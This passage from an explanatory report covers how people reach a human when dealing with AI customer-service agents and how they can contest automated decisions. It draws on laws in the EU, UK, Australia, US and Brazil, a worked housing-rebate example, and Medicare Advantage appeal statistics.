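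Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service took effect in late December 2025 and gave companies twelve months to adapt. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and water. Customers can ask for a person, and the target is to answer 95 per cent of such telephone requests in under three minutes on average. A regulator can check that figure from a call log more easily than it can judge good faith, but it can't tell from an average how long the slowest callers waited.

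Brazil's Decree 11,034 of 2022 regulates opening hours instead of waiting times. Companies in federally regulated sectors, such as banking, telecommunications and air travel, must keep at least one customer service channel open at all times and have people answer the telephone for at least eight hours a day. They must respond to a complaint or request within seven calendar days.

| Rule | Status | Who must comply | Access to a person | Time limit |
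|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Enacted, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Private businesses with over $500 million in revenue | A simple request on every service platform | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| New York City, proposed rule | Proposed, as of 26 November 2026 | Businesses serving city consumers, perhaps not federally regulated ones | A single-step transfer, or instructions if nobody is free | None fixed |
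| EU, Directive 2023/2673 | In application since 19 June 2026 | Sellers of financial services at a distance | Human intervention on request, mainly before the contract | None |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Enacted, with twelve months to adapt | Large companies and basic services | A person on request | Three minutes for 95 per cent of calls, on average |
| Brazil, Decree 11,034 | In force since 2022 | Companies in federally regulated sectors | People on the telephone at least eight hours a day | Seven days to respond |

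None of these rules would clearly cover a public housing agency, but the agency could voluntarily adopt the best of them: New York's button, a published waiting time like Spain's, and guaranteed telephone hours like Brazil's.

### The steps of a handoff

A transfer can start when the customer asks for one, the agent keeps failing, the case is too risky for the agent, or the customer is in distress. A request is the easiest of these to detect. Ordinary software outside the model can act on words like "person" or "representative", so the agent can't talk the customer out of the transfer.

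To catch repeated failure, the organisation has to define it. The housing agency might count a tenant rewording the same question twice, or a repair tool returning two errors in a row. This definition would catch the refused tenant if she persists, but not if she gives up after the first refusal.

Staff can list the risks that call for a transfer in advance. The agency's list might include water near electrical fittings, a smell of gas and any mention of eviction. Distress is the hardest to recognise, because a desperate person may write politely and an angry message may come from someone who is only annoyed. A needless transfer takes a few minutes of an officer's time, while a missed one can leave a tenant without heat or money, so the agency has good reason to transfer on weak signs of distress.

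The officer who takes over needs a record of the case. A useful one includes:

- what the tenant wants, in her own words
- what the agent has done, what it tried without success and what it promised
- the documents and figures it relied on
- why the transfer happened
- any language or accessibility needs.

If the agent writes a summary, the officer should also have the conversation and the original documents. A summary that reads "income above the limit" repeats the agent's mistake as if it were a finding, while the letter from the insurance company shows that the money came only once. The agent should also stop acting on the case from the moment of transfer. Otherwise it might send the tenant a formal refusal while the officer is still reading her file.

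The next step is the identity check. If the tenant logged in before she opened the chat, the system can pass that result to the officer so that the tenant does not have to prove her identity again. But a fraudster who finds an open chat on a library computer could use the transfer to ask the officer to send a refund to a new bank account. The agency can limit both repeated checks and fraud by matching the check to the request. Changing bank details calls for a fresh check, such as a call to the number on file, while reporting a leak calls for little more than an address.

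The tenant needs to know roughly how long she will wait. An estimate takes little effort to provide and lets a caller with a sleeping baby decide whether to hold or book an appointment. An earlier version of AB 1609 would have required businesses to estimate the wait and let customers choose between text, email and telephone, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The enacted law includes neither requirement.

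The order of the queue matters as well as its length. If the agency takes contacts strictly in order of arrival, a man with water coming through his ceiling may wait behind six people asking about office hours. New York's proposal would not fix this, because a business with an unreasonably long queue could comply by giving him an email address.

Levitin's objection applies to what happens once somebody answers. At a minimum, the person who receives a transfer should be able to do everything the agent could. An organisation that connects its agent directly to the rebate and repair databases may have left its helpline staff with read-only screens, so that each transfer moves the tenant to someone with less power. At the housing agency, the officer should be able to reopen a repair, correct an income entry and hold back a rent demand while a colleague carries out any formal review.

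Before the officer closes the case, someone has to check that the correction reached the rent-collection system and the agent's records. Otherwise, the tenant may get the same refusal the next time she opens the chat. The officer then closes the case by telling her what changed, preferably in writing and with a reference number. The agency can count the case as solved if she does not have to contact it again about the same problem within, for example, a month.

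### People who cannot use the digital channel

A transfer button helps only people who can reach it. People who have no smartphone, read poorly or find typing painful because of arthritis may never start the chat. AB 1609 does little for them because it requires online businesses that have a customer service telephone line to post the number on their website, where someone who is offline will not see it. Printing the number on letters and bills would reach more of these people.

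A telephone line does not suit everyone either. Deaf customers may need text or a relay service, in which an operator passes messages between speech and text, and others need an interpreter. Some people need a person at a front desk. Identity checks can shut these people out if the only accepted proof is a code sent to a mobile phone, so the desk should be able to accept paper documents.

Many people in this position rely on a relative or a support worker to call for them. An agency representative who follows the rules strictly will refuse to discuss the account with anyone but the account holder. The agency can avoid this by letting tenants name a helper in advance and recording what that person may do. A helper who may report repairs does not need access to the tenant's bank details. None of this requires new technology, but it does require staff to keep the desk open and answer the post,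 and that spending is easy to cut once most tenants use the chat.

### How often agents transfer the right cases

In the New York debate, the city relied on older research by Gartner, a consultancy, which found that chatbots resolved 17 per cent of billing disputes and 58 per cent of returns or cancellations, according to Under30CEO. This suggests that disputes most need a route to a person. But the figures do not measure whether transfers happen when they should, because they do not include how many of the unresolved customers asked for a person or got one. The rates also may not apply to today's agents, which can use software tools that many older chatbots lacked.

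To measure escalation properly, an organisation has to track both missed transfers and needless ones. Suppose the housing agent handles 1,000 chats in a week and 100 of them need a person. The agent transfers 150 chats, of which 80 needed it. It has missed 20 of the 100 chats that needed a person, and 70 of its 150 transfers were unnecessary. Many companies would report a third figure, often called the containment rate, which is the share of chats the agent handled without a transfer. Here it is 85 per cent, which looks like success, but the chats it counts include the 20 that should have been transferred.

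Missed transfers are harder to count than needless ones, which officers see, because they are among the 850 chats that nobody looked at. A reviewer who read 100 of those chats at random would expect to find two or three missed cases, and would have about an 8 per cent chance of finding none. The agency would do better to start with chats where the tenant came back within a week, telephoned afterwards or left in the middle of a dispute, and to add a random sample to catch people who gave up.

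## How can a person contest a decision made by an AI system?

Even after reaching a person, the refused tenant has to contest the refusal to get it changed. Organisations often offer people in her position an explanation or advice on how to do better next time, which can be useful but is not an appeal.

### One refused mortgage

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a first-time buyer called Aisha. Her bank's automated system refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high for her income. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose repayments exceed 40 per cent of income, and its records show Aisha earning $5,000 a month and repaying $2,300, or 46 per cent.

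An explanation gives Aisha the reason the bank refused her, which is that her debt repayments are 46 per cent of her income and the limit is 40. Recourse is what she could change to be accepted next time, in this case by cutting her repayments by $300 a month. When she contests the decision, she argues that the refusal was wrong. The bank's records still include a car loan of $500 a month that she paid off in the spring, and without it her ratio is 36 per cent. If she had followed the recourse advice, she would have spent months reducing debts that were already within the limit.

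*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which assumes that the decision was right, from contesting, which starts from the suspicion that it was wrong and looks for evidence. Huang and Grote add that recourse aims to change a future decision, while contesting aims to change a past one. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes reviewing, correcting or rerunning it.

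Huang and Grote distinguish between enough evidence to start a review and enough to overturn the decision. Their definition requires only enough to start a review. A letter from the car lender should get Aisha a review at once. The letter becomes enough to overturn the refusal once the bank confirms it and recalculates the ratio.

For an explanation, Aisha needs to know which factor decided her case. For recourse, she needs to know a factor she can change and how much it would have to change. To contest the refusal, she needs to see the figures the bank holds about her so that she can compare them with her own papers.

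### Why an explanation rarely wins an appeal

Much of the research is on counterfactual explanations, which describe how the outcome would change if some fact about the person were different. The bank might tell Aisha that it would have approved her with a ratio under 40 per cent. She knows her ratio is 36, so she would notice the mistake immediately. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that it would have approved a smaller mortgage, which wouldn't help her find the mistake.

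Many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, and the organisation usually chooses which to disclose. It has little reason to choose the one that exposes its own error. Discrimination is even harder to find this way. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who is neither white nor a man. She would have got an interview as a white man, but changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. With five such characteristics, each with two possible values, someone would have to check 31 combinations. People also cannot easily change these characteristics, so advice designed for recourse will tend to leave them out.

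Freiesleben and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by mathematical proof. They examined counterfactuals and two other common methods. LIME estimates how each factor pushes the result in cases close to the person's own, and Anchors finds conditions that are enough to fix the result. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. That looks absurd and may well reveal an error, but the model could be wrong about slightly different applicants while her own refusal is correct. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so finding one is a weak reason to reverse a particular decision.

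Freiesleben and colleagues instead propose holding the bank to its own standard. A bank cannot know who will repay, so it sets a threshold for lending, such as a 90 per cent chance of repayment. If Aisha's true circumstances put her at 94 per cent and the bank's system put her at 85, the refusal was wrong by the bank's own rule, even if she later lost her job and defaulted. They identify three kinds of evidence that can support such a challenge.

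Incorrect data is the simplest ground for contesting a decision, and it is Aisha's. She needs to be able to see her record and test whether the corrected figures change the result. Huang and Grote likewise conclude that asking people to confirm their records is easier and more reliable than hoping an explanation will expose the mistake.

The second kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same method, all about equally accurate, and 30 approve Aisha while 70 refuse her. Then 70 models are wrong if the facts justify approval, and 30 are wrong if they don't. Unless the bank has a reason to prefer the model it used, the chance that this model was wrong about her is therefore at least 30 per cent. That seems a good reason to review the decision but a weaker reason to reverse it, since most of the models refused her.

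The third is evidence the system did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof assumes that the decision-maker uses the evidence perfectly, which a tired loan officer may not do.

The two papers differ over how willing organisations will be to cooperate. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a bank and a reliable borrower want the same thing, though they accept that many real disputes are more hostile. Huang and Grote treat the relationship as adversarial. They would let people put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. Unlimited questions could allow someone to copy the model or infer other people's private data. Case workers are expensive, but without one, a frightened applicant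 who doesn't know statistics may waste the few questions allowed.

Both papers deal mainly with predictions, whereas a rent rebate usually depends on a rule. Whether the tenant's insurance payout was regular income can be checked in her papers, so nobody has to predict it. Her appeal should therefore be easier than Aisha's would be if the dispute were about Aisha's chance of repaying. But because the tenant's case depends on a rule, a sympathetic fact outside that rule may not help her unless the officer has some discretion.

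### The right to contest in EU law

The main legal route in the EU is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if it needs to do so to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must set its own suitable safeguards. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records.

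The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A woman known as OQ had been refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

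The CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It also held that a law authorising fully automated decisions must give people the right to human intervention, to give their view and to challenge the decision. A public housing agency would most likely rely on such a law. If no law authorised its agent to refuse rebates on its own, a tenant could challenge a refusal as unlawful even if the agent had calculated her income correctly.

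The tenant also has a right to an explanation. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer, CK, could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because she failed an automated credit assessment. The credit company told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the information it gave her suggested she was creditworthy.

The CJEU ruled that she could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement. The court reasoned that people who do not understand why a decision went against them cannot effectively contest it.

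The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Freiesleben and colleagues find this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual explanation, too weak to overturn a decision, and Huang and Grote consider it unlikely to be enough on its own. The court also pointed to a separate right of access, which lets people check that the data about them is correct. Someone in Aisha's position should ask for the data first, then for the explanation.

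An organisation that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data cannot simply refuse to give one. The authority or court examines the material in private and weighs the competing interests, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Article 22 obliges the bank to reconsider, but it doesn't say what would justify changing the result. If the bank refuses again, Aisha can complain to the data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for an infringement, but this can take years. OQ complained to the authority in October 2018 and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, after which the case returned to a German court. CK won an enforceable decision in Austria in October 2019 and was still trying to get it enforced when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

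The GDPR may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments to the AI Act are now law but the proposed GDPR amendments are not. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Their position would let an organisation treat access requests as excessive if it can demonstrate an abusive intention, for instance where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). That wording should not affect a tenant who asks once for her file. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

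### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 seems easy to avoid, because an organisation could have an employee sign each refusal and then argue that a human made the decision.

SCHUFA made a version of this argument, because the lender took the final step. The CJEU applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the real doubt was whether a score could count as a decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself the decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on the score and refused applicants in almost all cases when it was insufficient.

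The Law360 commentary *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that Article 22 applied even if bank staff were involved, because they were following the scores. That is a fair reading of the result, but the court reached it by treating the score itself as the decision. The court did not specify how much work a human must do for a decision to fall outside the article, or what percentage counts as "almost all cases".

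The officer who approves 300 refusals a day has 96 seconds for each if she works eight hours without breaks. The tenant's lawyer can argue that her approval was a formality, so the decision remained automated. The lawyer can also argue, following SCHUFA, that the agent's recommendation was itself the decision because officers almost always follow it.

The agency could argue that officers follow the agent because it is usually right, so better evidence than the approval rate would be whether the officer opened the bank statements, how long she spent on them, whether she had the power to reach a different result and whether she ever did. A signature backed by records of such a review may well take the case outside Article 22, but a single click approving a list of 40 names probably won't.

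A tenant whose file an officer really considered may have weaker rights under data protection law than one whose refusal was fully automated. The first tenant's case may also be harder to argue. Huang and Grote point out that when a person decides with the help of a recommendation, someone contesting the decision has to find out how that person used it. The recommendation may have been sound and the officer's use of it wrong, or the other way round.

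### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

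The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers the systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess credit or eligibility for public benefits, but not those that manage critical infrastructure. Other laws can make exceptions to it, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It doesn't include a right to a new decision, so a person would have to use the explanation in an appeal under another law.

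It is unclear whether she can use it yet. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone Annex III systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. In April, Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) had described the new date as the common position of the Council and the Parliament.

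It is unsettled whether Article 86 still applies from its original date of August 2026. One could argue that it does, because the article is not in the postponed chapter, which contains most of those duties. But the article only covers high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in that chapter.

Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people about the use of these systems, but Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists that duty as subject to a grace period. If Article 86 kept its old date, people could demand an explanation of a system before anyone had to tell them it was being used. Until a court or the legislature settles whether the date changed, a person in the EU would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

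### The United Kingdom and Australia

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three EU exceptions, as long as they have another lawful basis for using the data and provide safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data are still more tightly restricted.

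The safeguards are close to those in the EU. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If it doesn't, they can complain to the regulator or go to court.

The UK Act addresses the nominal signature. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The 96-second approval would be hard to defend under this test, but the Act doesn't say how much involvement is enough. Much will therefore depend on the regulator's guidance, and ministers can also make regulations on this.

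Australia's guidance for federal agencies has a much lower threshold. The Digital Transformation Agency asks whether AI "materially influenced" an action, which includes recommending a decision to a human or supplying substantive analysis for a decision. Careful review and sign-off by an officer does not change whether the agency should tell the person. The guidance lists housing among the services where an effect may be significant.

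Agencies should give people a timely opportunity to challenge an AI system's decision, with at least the review rights they would have if a human had made it. These rights may include merits review, in which the reviewer can reconsider the whole decision, and judicial review, in which a court examines whether it was lawful. Someone at the agency should also be able to answer a court's or tribunal's questions about what the AI system did, which would be hard if the agency bought the system as a finished product and never asked how it worked.

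The guidance creates no new right of appeal, and it would apply to a state housing agency only if the agency chose to adopt it. The Digital Transformation Agency says a consistent legal framework for automated decisions is still being developed. The Attorney-General's Department is leading that work in response to the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt scheme. For now, an applicant has to rely on existing law, such as the right to request reasons under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977.

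| Route | Status | Trigger | What the person can ask for | Exceptions and limits | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | In force, with GDPR amendments under negotiation | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and contest the decision, and an explanation under Article 15 | Contract, authorising law or explicit consent, all with safeguards | Reconsideration, a complaint to the authority, court action, compensation |
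| EU, AI Act Article 86 | Enacted, start date unsettled | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Critical infrastructure, and exceptions in other laws | The explanation, but no new decision |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest | Tighter restrictions for sensitive data | Reconsideration, a complaint to the regulator, court action |
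| Australia, agency guidance | Guidance, with legislation planned | Material influence by AI on an action with a legal or significant effect | Notice and a timely chance to challenge | No new legal rights | Merits or judicial review where existing law allows it |

### When one refusal rests on many steps

An agent's refusal can depend on dozens of small steps, some of them taken by other companies' software, whereas a credit score is a single number from a single company.

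At the housing agency, one company might retrieve the tenant's bank statements with her permission. A second company's model labels each payment as wages, a gift or something else. The agent then adds up the regular income, compares it with the limit and drafts the letter. If the labelling model marks the insurance payout as regular income, the refusal will be wrong even if every later step works correctly. Errors also add up when each step is very reliable. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 18 per cent of cases will contain at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes will be harmless, but someone has to find the harmful ones.

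The CJEU saw a similar problem in SCHUFA, which involved a borrower, a lender and a credit agency. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could not demand the reasoning from the agency, and the lender generally did not have that reasoning to provide. The court solved this by treating the agency's score as a decision.

By the same reasoning, the company that labels payments might be responsible for a decision if its label settles the outcome in almost every case. This is uncertain, because the court was considering a score that assessed a person's overall ability to pay, and a label on one payment covers much less. The more evenly the steps influence the outcome, the harder it is to call any one of them decisive.

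The tenant can still hold the agency responsible because it sent the refusal, but she may not be able to find out how the decision was made. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that complexity does not relieve an organisation of its duty to explain, so the agency cannot simply reply that the agent did many things. It has to trace the refusal to the step that caused it and tell her that the agent counted an insurance payment as regular income. It should not send her 60 pages of logs instead.

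To review a contested decision, the agency needs to save each value the agent used, where it came from, and which version of which system produced it. Running the case again is a poor substitute, because a supplier may have updated its model since, and a language model can give a different answer to the same file. The agency also needs contracts that oblige suppliers to answer questions about a disputed step within days, because a supplier that takes two months will hold up the whole appeal.

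### The tenant's appeal from start to finish

Suppose the income limit for a rebate is $3,000 a month and the tenant's household earns $2,600. She also received $6,000 from her insurer after a burglary. The agent counted this as income spread over twelve months, which brought the monthly total to $3,100, and refused a rebate worth $250 a month.

The appeal begins with the notice of refusal. Under the Australian guidance, the notice should state in plain and concise language that an AI system materially influenced the decision, what reviews are available and how to ask for one. The agency could also give the person a chance to object before it refuses, by sending a message such as "we are about to count $500 a month from your insurer as income."

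The notice should also give reasons specific enough to dispute. She can't check "Your income is above the limit" against her papers, but she would see the mistake at once if the notice listed the three figures behind the $3,100. Recourse advice, which would be to earn $100 less a month, would be worse than useless here because the $3,100 is wrong.

Next, she needs access to the record: the bank statements, the labels, the calculation and any messages the agent sent her about her claim. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has one month to respond to an access request and can take two more if the request is complex. That is a long time to go without a rebate, so the agency should include the basic figures in the refusal letter and leave only the rest for a formal request. The file may also contain her adult son's payslips. He has his own right to see them, but the agency should not assume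 that his mother may see them too.

She then sends the insurer's letter, which shows a single payment for stolen belongings. The agency should accept it by post, at the desk or as a photograph, without making her fit it into the categories of the original form. If the form has no box for "one-off payment", that may have caused the error. She should also be able to add facts nobody asked about, such as that her son moved out last month and his wages no longer count.

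The letter should go to a reviewer who did not approve the refusal and who can change it. The reviewer should start from the bank statements and the insurer's letter, not from the agent's summary, and write down the reasons for upholding or overturning the refusal. If the reviewer upholds it, the tenant needs those reasons for the next stage, which may be a tribunal or a court. The agency should tell her how to take her case there and by what date.

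What happens to her rent during the review can matter as much as the result. A three-month review would leave her $750 short, and she may fall into arrears because of the decision she is disputing. The GDPR lets people who dispute the accuracy of their data ask an organisation to restrict its use of that data while it checks, but that would not by itself give her a rebate.

The agency could pay a provisional rebate and recover the money if she loses. This is easiest to justify for someone who already had a rebate and lost it, because it keeps things as they were. For a new applicant, it creates a debt that she may struggle to repay. A more cautious option is to charge the full rent but suspend late fees and any step towards eviction over the disputed $250 until the review ends. That costs the agency very little and prevents an eviction, which a later refund could not undo.

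If she wins after three months, redress should include a new decision backdated to the original date, the $750 and the removal of any late fees or arrears notices. The agency should tell anyone it informed about the arrears, such as a debt collector or a credit agency, that the information was wrong. It also has to get the payment label corrected at its source, or the agent may count the same payout again at her next annual review.

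Her appeal has also revealed a fault that probably affected other people. The agency should look for every household whose assessed income has included an insurance payment since the agent or the labelling model began treating such payments as regular. If it finds 90 such refusals, staff should reassess all of them, either themselves or with a corrected calculation they have checked, because the unmodified agent would probably repeat its error.

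If 35 of the refusals turn out to be wrong, the agency should correct them without waiting for appeals, because some tenants will have missed the deadline and others will have believed the refusal was correct. It should send each household the new decision and the money, rather than an invitation to apply again. It should also look for rebates that were approved but were too small because of the mistake, since those tenants are even less likely to complain.

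### Belo's suspended accounts

Many people who lose access to a service have no tribunal to turn to and depend on the company's own appeal process. In April 2026, an automated system suspended more than 60 accounts that employees at the company Belo used for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Belo regained access after about 15 hours.

This was fast for an appeal, but suspending 60 accounts for 15 hours meant 900 hours of lost access, although some of those hours presumably fell at night. For staff who relied on Claude for their work, the suspension took effect immediately, before any appeal. In the tenant's case, the agency can delay eviction during a review, but Belo had no comparable protection while it waited.

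A provider can have good reason to suspend an account before reviewing it. If someone has stolen the account and is using it to attack other people, leaving it open during a 15-hour review could do serious harm. The case for suspension is stronger for the flagged account than for others in the same organisation, unless there is some sign that the organisation itself is behind the misuse. A provider could suspend the flagged account, limit what the others can do and call the customer's administrator before suspending the whole organisation.

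Article 22 of the GDPR would not have given Belo a right to contest the suspension, because the GDPR protects individuals, not companies. An employee might try to invoke Article 22 for her own account, but she would have to show that losing a work tool for 15 hours affected her significantly. A business customer's rights mostly come from its contract. Before relying on a provider, the customer should find out how to appeal a suspension, how long a reply takes at weekends, and whether the appeal form works for someone whose account is already locked.

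The restored accounts suggest that the suspension should not have lasted, and perhaps that it should not have happened. The customer also needs to know the reason for it, because otherwise they can't tell whether the same activity will trigger another suspension. One case can't show how well appeals work in general. To show that, a provider would have to publish how many suspensions customers appeal, how many it reverses and how long the slowest reversals take, with separate figures for large organisations and for individuals with a single account.

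## Does human review correct wrong decisions, and must the reviewer be human?

A reversal rate is easy to misread. Suppose, for illustration, that the housing agency and others like it make 100,000 decisions, and 5,000 of them are wrong and go against the applicant. If 10 per cent of those applicants contest, reviewers see 500 wrong decisions. If they correct 80 per cent of these, they put right 400. The reviewers have done fairly well, but 4,600 wrong decisions still stand, and review has corrected only 8 per cent of the errors.

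Some people also contest correct decisions. If they contest 2 per cent of the other 95,000, the reviewers receive another 1,900 cases. If the reviewers uphold all of those, they overturn 400 of 2,400 decisions, or about 17 per cent. A journalist who sees that figure may conclude that the agent gets one decision in six wrong, when it gets one in twenty wrong. A manager may prefer to report an equally misleading figure, that the agency reversed 400 of 100,000 decisions, or 0.4 per cent.

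The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the invented example | Contested decisions | Errors corrected | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 400 (8%) | 17% |
| Reviewers correct every wrong decision they see | 2,400 | 500 (10%) | 21% |
| 20% of people with a wrong decision contest it | 2,900 | 800 (16%) | 28% |
| Only 0.5% of people with a correct decision contest it | 975 | 400 (8%) | 41% |

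Perfect reviewers would correct 100 more errors, while getting twice as many wronged people to contest would correct 400 more. In the last row, the overturn rate more than doubles even though the agent and the reviewers are as good as before. This could happen if the agency wrote clearer refusal letters and people without a case stopped appealing.

### Appeals against US health insurers

Some of the best real-world figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Its insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per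 cent. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered.

Multiplying these figures gives about 380,000 denials reversed on appeal, or 9 per cent of the total. Nobody appealed another 3.6 million. The share of those that were wrong may be lower than 80 per cent, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. KFF also points out that a reversal may mean the original request lacked the right documents, in which case the insurer's decision may have been reasonable given the papers it had.

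A random sample avoids the first of these problems because it includes denials that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department took one for a 2022 study of 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage organisations. Experts reviewed 250 prior authorization denials from 2019 and judged 13 per cent to be wrong, according to the physical therapists' association (APTA, 2022). That is far below the overturn rate on appeal, but if the same rate held in 2024, insurers wrongly denied more than 500,000 requests that year. The true figure for 2024 could be quite different, because the sample is small and old.

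The inspector general has since looked at admissions to skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers 19 organisations in June 2024. They denied 12 per cent of requests, patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the organisations reversed 95 per cent of the denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. An insurer that reverses almost every appealed denial has a serious problem with its initial reviews or with how it collects documents, and patients have to wait in either case.

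An advocacy group on the insurers' side told MedCity News (2026) that the data is out of date because health plans have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations across their markets. AHIP, which represents insurers, said the inspector general ignored wide differences in the cost and quality of nursing facilities. Neither point explains why insurers reversed nearly every nursing-facility denial that patients appealed. Still, fewer checks may well mean fewer denials today, and uneven quality is a good reason to check requests.

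| Setting | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | HHS OIG |
| Traditional Medicare, selected services, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | KFF |

Newer figures are harder to use. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the overturn rate for 2025 at 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43 per cent in the federal insurance marketplace. The drop from 81 to 67 per cent doesn't show that anything changed, because the 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and only non-urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so one that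 reports overturning 0 per cent may have rejected every appeal or received none.

The differences between programmes may reflect the reviews more than the initial decisions. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look more closely at the first appeal. If so, a high overturn rate is partly a sign that the review works.

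### What part did automation play?

These appeal figures do not separate denials influenced by software from denials people made unaided. The closest look inside the companies is *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, who obtained internal documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS covering 2019 to 2022.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. When it tested one model, staff recorded faster handling and more denials. According to the meeting minutes, the extra denials came from evidence the original reviewers had missed. That could be true, and such evidence would justify more denials, but an outsider would have to reread the files to know.

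A company that wants more denials can get them from human reviewers as well as from software. At Humana, the denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54 per cent between 2020 and 2022, after the company held training sessions for its human reviewers, including one in which it stressed how expensive these hospitals were. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not establish how far Humana used automation, but it called the insurers' data troubling whether software or human discretion caused the denials.

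The contractor naviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth's parent group, handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's review. It denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its denials on appeal, according to HHS OIG. A company presentation from 2022 describes a naviHealth coordinator using an algorithm, nH Predict, to determine the best placement for a patient. The presentation shows that the algorithm was part of the process, but not that it caused any particular denial.

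In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group met to explore how machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct bad denials before patients had to appeal. It could also use them to deny care to people who were unlikely to appeal, which would lower its overturn rate. The record of the meeting doesn't show which use the company intended.

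### Who does not appeal?

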